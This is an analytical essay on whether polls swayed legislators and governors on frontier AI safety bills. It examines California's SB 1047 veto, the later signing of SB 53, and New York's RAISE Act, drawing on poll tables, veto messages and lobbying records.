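The Chamber timed its poll best, getting the result into Politico's California newsletter just before the Assembly voted. Members who read it there could not check the question at first, because the Chamber withheld the full results for some hours. Politico also reported AIPI's new figure of 70 percent, which pointed the other way. A busy member would probably have ignored both polls, and the Assembly passed the bill the same day. Some of the 13 members who answered the roll but did not vote may have found the Chamber's number a convenient excuse, though none is known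 to have said so.

The following year, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave reasons for amendments to SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor bill. In July 2025 the committee strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty to report imminent dangers within 24 hours. It credited the audits to the expert working group that Newsom had convened after his veto. By September, the committee was listing more than a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of the audits.

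Two of AIPI's August 2024 poll questions apply directly to SB 53. The bill's September text allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, which only 25 percent had favoured, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although 69 percent had wanted them covered. Committee staff write bill analyses to explain the law and list a bill's supporters and opponents, so they would rarely mention a poll even if members had read one. Still, in both years the changes went the way organised opponents wanted and against the majorities AIPI had published.

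### Reassurance

Polls may matter most to legislators who already agree with the results. A member who likes a bill but has heard from a major donor, a former Speaker and several employers that it will ruin the state's economy may want reassurance that voters would forgive a yes vote. A poll can provide that without changing anyone's position, and the roll call would not show the effect because the member would vote yes with or without the poll.

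If polls reassured the bill's supporters, support should have held up under pressure, and it mostly did. After three months of lobbying and Pelosi's statement, the bill kept all but two of its votes in the Senate. But Democrats had other reasons to keep supporting it. A colleague had written the bill and had just amended it to meet the main complaints, and Elon Musk had endorsed it two days before the Assembly vote. Members could also expect Newsom to take the blame for whatever happened next, since opponents were already concentrating on a veto. Any one of these reasons could have kept the vote steady without a poll.

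Polls also affect the other side's spending. The clearest visible response to polls on SB 1047 was further polling. The Chamber began polling within days of AIPI's early-August poll, though it may have planned its poll long before, and AIPI answered its critics with the joint poll in September.

### An experiment that a sponsor could run

Advocacy groups could measure their influence much better than they do. A group planning to poll on a bill could interview enough people to estimate opinion in each district, randomly choose half the legislators, and have its lobbyists show only that half the results for their districts. It could give the other half their results after the vote.

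One state has too few legislators for this experiment. California has 120, so each half would have 60, and the experiment would reliably detect only an effect of about 25 points. Pooling California with New York (213 legislators), Massachusetts (200) and Illinois (177) would give 710, or 355 in each half, which is enough to detect an effect of 10 to 11 points. The final vote would often be the wrong outcome to measure. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, and an effect can't be detected when everyone votes the same way. A poll has more room to affect whether a member signs on as a co-author or votes for a weakening amendment.

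The group would have to withhold a useful poll result from half the legislature until after the vote. A lobbyist trying to pass a bill this year has little reason to agree. A donor has good reason to ask for the test, though, because it would help them decide whether to pay for more polls.

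## Testing whether polls moved governors

Researchers can compare legislators' votes on a bill, but a governor makes one decision, and there is no comparison governor who did not see the poll. Governors do explain vetoes in writing, and usually important signings too. A reader can check whether the stated reasons mention voters, whether the governor changed position after a poll came out, and whether the final text moved towards what the polls favoured. Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York both had polls showing large majorities for a frontier AI safety bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a lighter bill a year later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but on terms that cut its penalties.

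### The polls aimed at Newsom

Supporters of SB 1047 published three polls that bore directly on Newsom's decision. An asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtraction.

| Poll | Interviews in 2024 | Population | Question | For % | Against % | Unsure % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | "California respondents" | Should Newsom sign or veto the bill if it passes? | 52 | 14 | 34 |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | Registered voters nationwide | Should Newsom sign or reject the bill? | 80 | 20 | None reported |
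| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | Likely California voters | Do you support or oppose the bill? | 62 | 25 | 13* |

Only the July poll asked Californians what their governor should do. In the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs, Democrats favoured signing by 66 to 7, and AIPI reported that 64 percent of tech workers wanted Newsom to sign. He could rely on the Democratic figure to see which way Democrats leaned, but it was little help in judging how many of them would remember the bill in a year.

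The three polls gave Newsom little reason to fear the consequences of a veto. He was in his last term. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that this would be unusual. SB 1047 had won 48 votes in the Assembly, and an override needed 54. Any punishment from voters would have to come in a future presidential primary, and no published poll had reported those voters' views separately.

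### What Newsom said that month

Newsom discussed the bill with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, on stage at the software company's Dreamforce conference on 17 September. He had 38 AI bills awaiting his decision. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he wanted bills that dealt with present problems without upsetting the industry, and said, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that he called some of the other bills "more surgical". Fortune (2024) quoted his concern that the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

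Newsom voiced these doubts on 17 September, a day before Economic Security Project Action published the YouGov result and only three days after AIPI and Ball finished interviewing for their joint poll. He therefore could not have read the YouGov release when he spoke, and he very probably had not seen the joint poll. He vetoed the bill twelve days later, so the two September polls did not reverse the position he had already signalled.

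Newsom described his decision differently to the Los Angeles Times. He had watched two AI experts argue backstage at Dreamforce for and against signing, according to the newspaper's *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but he was describing persuasion by people who could reach him, and a poll can only influence him that way if one of those people brings it up.

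Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted any solution to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, but he agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

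Newsom's veto message doesn't mention polls, voters or public opinion. He used the word "public" repeatedly, but only for people the state has to protect or for their safety and good. The omission is weak evidence about whether polls influenced him, because a governor who rejects a popular bill has no reason to bring up its popularity.

### Doubts about the bill's design

Supporters of SB 1047 did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody wanted the bill rejected for being too soft on small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that small developers would be exempt, and supporters had given them. One of the blog's anonymous sources gave a more charitable explanation, that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Astral Codex Ten objected that a terrorist who adapts a model for an attack will not comply with rules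 on use.

Newsom's later conduct is a better test of his objection to SB 1047 than guesses about his sincerity. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also picks out developers by size. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as covering anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and proposed narrowing it further with a revenue test. If ignoring small models was reason enough to veto SB 1047, it should have been reason enough to veto SB 53.

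A defender of Newsom could argue that his objection to SB 1047's scope mattered only because the bill's duties were so strict. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so people might have taken a release under it as a sign of safety. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do, so a release under it would suggest less about safety. Newsom's complaint about missing evidence doesn't need this defense, since he acted on it by convening experts the same day.

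### The House Democrats and Nancy Pelosi

Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats explained their objections to the bill in a letter to Newsom on 15 August 2024, which Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) describes. They said that methods for understanding AI risk were still in their infancy, and that the bill focused too much on extreme and hypothetical dangers and too little on misinformation and deepfakes. They also warned that it could harm the state's economy, and thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what people do with their products.

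Much of what Newsom said at Dreamforce matches the letter, including his contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and his concerns about open source and the state's economy. The veto message shares the letter's complaint about immature science, but its objection about small models is not among the letter's arguments that Roll Call reported. This overlap cannot show that the letter persuaded him, because AI companies were making many of the same points, and The American Prospect found that the letter echoed the language of industry lobbyists.

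Pelosi's part is harder to judge. She issued a public statement against the bill and posted praise less than an hour after the veto. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report on the veto, called her close to Newsom and said observers widely saw her intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for her seat in Congress. The report names nobody who said so from direct knowledge. Garrison Lovely went further in The Guardian, writing that the "death knell" probably came from Pelosi. He was right to hedge, because he cited no one in the governor's office. *Governor Newsom vetoes sweeping AI regulation SB 1047*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, more cautiously reported that observers pointed to both the lobbying and the opposition in Congress.

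### Lobbyists, donors and tax revenue

Public records and named witnesses support part of the case against the industry. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California in the first half of 2024 on dozens of policies, including SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the attempt to recall him, including the investor Ron Conway, who also fought SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, according to The American Prospect. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday party in breach of the state's COVID rules.

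None of this shows that a donor asked for a veto, or that Newsom gave one in return. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, wrote that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill" and that the governor owed him favours. Transformer headlined its article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The strongest on-the-record testimony comes from two people outside the governor's office. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that a politician planning a presidential run would find it scary to have angered technology donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition.

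Cutler also suggested that a governor might protect the technology industry for the sake of the state budget, because the industry drives the biggest swings in California's income tax revenue. A governor with no ties to donors would have the same motive, though supporters of the bill tended to treat concern for the industry as proof of influence.

Newsom does not always side with the technology industry. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of a trade group that counts Facebook's parent company and Google among its members. He had earlier signed a children's privacy law that technology companies went to court to block. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said Newsom rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of the industry. SB 1047 was different because prominent Democrats joined the companies in opposing it, so Newsom could side with the companies and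 still have support within his own party, regardless of what AIPI's respondents thought.

### Whether the veto cost him anything

Campaigners said that Newsom had defied the public, which was a reasonable but overstated claim. Lovely wrote that six statewide polls presenting arguments for and against the bill had found strong majorities for it. He probably counted David Binder Research's poll, whose main question gave no argument against the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said after the veto that 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill, but that was YouGov's figure for voters who wanted Newsom to sign it. Its figure for support was slightly lower. AIPI's poll with Ball is better evidence for the campaigners' claim, because the supporters' side led even when the opposing argument was similar to Newsom's, that AI laws should focus on present harms.

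No pollster seems to have published a question about the veto afterwards, and no sign has emerged that Newsom lost support over it. That is weak evidence either way. Suppose 13 percent of California voters had heard a fair amount about the bill, the same share that had heard that much about AI safety rules in Massachusetts two years later, and 62 percent of them supported it. Those supporters would make up 8 percent of voters. If a quarter of them had turned against Newsom over the veto, his approval rating would have fallen by 2 points. Two statewide surveys of about 1,000 people each could not reliably detect a change that small. Even a larger drop would have been hard to attribute to the veto, because the presidential election came five weeks later.

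Newsom also vetoed a bill to make kindergarten compulsory, citing a cost of $268 million a year, although he had long championed early education. After the veto, EdSource's *Poll finds most Californians support mandatory kindergarten* reported that likely voters favoured the requirement by 57 to 33 percent, with 70 percent of Democrats in favour. The poll did not ask whether the veto made voters think less of Newsom. To show a governor how much support a veto lost him, a sponsor would have to ask that question of people who had heard of the veto before the interview.

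### Why Newsom signed SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The signing is a more useful case than the veto because his position on frontier AI safety bills had changed. As far as pollsters could tell, public opinion barely moved over that year, with large majorities favouring safety rules in both 2024 and 2025, so it is unlikely to explain the change by itself.

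SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but SB 53 did not. The committee called SB 53 a "light-touch" bill that let developers write their own plans and only required them to explain how they handled catastrophic risks. According to Senator Wiener's office, the bill turned voluntary commitments into law, so companies that kept those commitments had little new to do. KQED titled its article *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

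Newsom also had the evidence he had demanded. The working group he announced with the veto published its report in June 2025, calling for transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Olle had doubted that the group would produce anything useful, because one of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up. But the report gave Wiener recommendations that Newsom could hardly disown.

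Opposition had also softened. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53 outright in September 2025. The Chamber of Commerce, which had paid for the hostile poll a year earlier, told the committee in July that it opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Two other business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, remained opposed.

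Newsom gave his own reasons twice that day. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) credited the expert report with providing "a roadmap" and pointed to the absence of national standards. In 2024 he had cited guidance that the federal U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing as part of the careful work under way, but a year later he treated the lack of federal policy as a reason for California to lead. His press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), cited no poll, but it quoted Wiener and the leaders of the working group and said the law would help build public trust in AI.

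Newsom's silence about the polls means more here than it did in the veto message, because a governor signing a popular bill gains by saying that it is popular. He had polls he could have quoted, but he presented the law as the work of experts, perhaps because expert support answered the critics he worried about in a way that majority support among voters did not.

Few polls were specific to SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published its California survey in October, after Newsom signed the bill. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group, so the governor's office could have heard the results early, though nothing suggests that it did. The group had finished its report before the survey interviews began.

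Public opinion could still have made Newsom more willing to act on AI safety in general. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he promised further action, and the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that day that the state would examine AI threats to its water and communications systems. A governor who thought voters were indifferent to AI safety would have had less need to promise anything. The polls would then help explain why California passed a law at all, but not why it passed this particular one. This argument is plausible, but Newsom was also responding to Wiener, Hollywood actors and a legislature that had backed SB 1047 by wide margins.

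### Hochul and the RAISE Act

In New York, the outcome matched the poll. Matthew Shelter published the Beacon Research figure of 84 percent on 9 June 2025, the legislature passed the RAISE Act within days, and Hochul signed it on 19 December. Judged by whether the governor's decision matched the polling, a test Newsom's veto failed, this looks like a success for the poll's unnamed client.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature pass agreed changes the next year, as New York governors often do. The agreement cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. She presented the result as building on California's law.

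A poll like Beacon's could have helped persuade Hochul to sign the bill without affecting the penalties. She could veto the bill, sign it as it stood, or sign it with changes. Shelter's summary of the bill fits a law with $30 million fines and one with $3 million fines equally well. The 84 percent therefore counted against a veto but gave Hochul no reason to prefer the stronger text. She could accept the industry's main request and still sign a bill that matched the summary those respondents supported.

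Supporters who wanted to defend the penalties could have asked voters to choose between a maximum penalty of $1 million and one of $10 million for a company worth billions, with a reason given for each. They could have published the results in the autumn, while Hochul was negotiating. A June poll came too early, and it asked about the general idea of the bill, which was the part least in danger.

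Even the claim about the signature is uncertain, because it assumes that Hochul might otherwise have vetoed the bill. A majority of her party's legislators had voted for it, and Newsom had signed a similar law in September without disaster, despite California's large technology industry. Unlike Newsom, Hochul faced reelection in November 2026, so she had more reason to care about a poll. But Shelter's article also included good news about her approval, and a governor who feels secure can risk disappointing people on a bill that few of them follow. The evidence for influence here is that Hochul's decision matched the poll, which is the weakest kind of evidence, and no one involved seems to have publicly credited the poll.

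Signings in 2026 add little to either case. In August, Newsom's office listed AB 1651, a bill about AI and the State Bar, among the bills he had signed, without giving reasons. Illinois' SB 315 had no opponents in the state House, which would be enough to explain a signature, whatever a governor said about public opinion.

### The records that would settle it

Staff papers would be the best evidence. State agencies in California analyse the bills that reach the governor, and New York's governors keep a file on each signed law, known as the bill jacket, with the letters and memos received before the decision. A dated memo that cited a poll and recommended signing because of it would be stronger evidence than any later interview. The drafts that Hochul's staff exchanged with the legislature would be too, because they would show when the penalties were cut and who asked for the cut. If the lower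 penalties were in the drafts from the beginning, polling in the autumn might not have preserved the original ones.

Interviews could supplement the papers if the questions are not leading. A former aide who is asked whether the polls mattered may say yes out of politeness. It is better to ask what material the governor had on the day of the decision, who spoke last and what that person argued, and then see whether the aide mentions a poll unprompted. It would be persuasive if two aides separately recalled the same number. AIPI and the bill's sponsors could help by saying which officials they briefed and when.

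The most interesting records are probably the governors' own polls. Politicians with national ambitions pay for private surveys, and campaign filings usually list the polling firm but not its questions. Newsom's pollsters may have asked about SB 1047, or only whether AI ranked among the issues that Democratic primary voters cared about. If they found that almost nobody would remember the bill, public opinion did influence the veto, by showing him that it carried little political risk.
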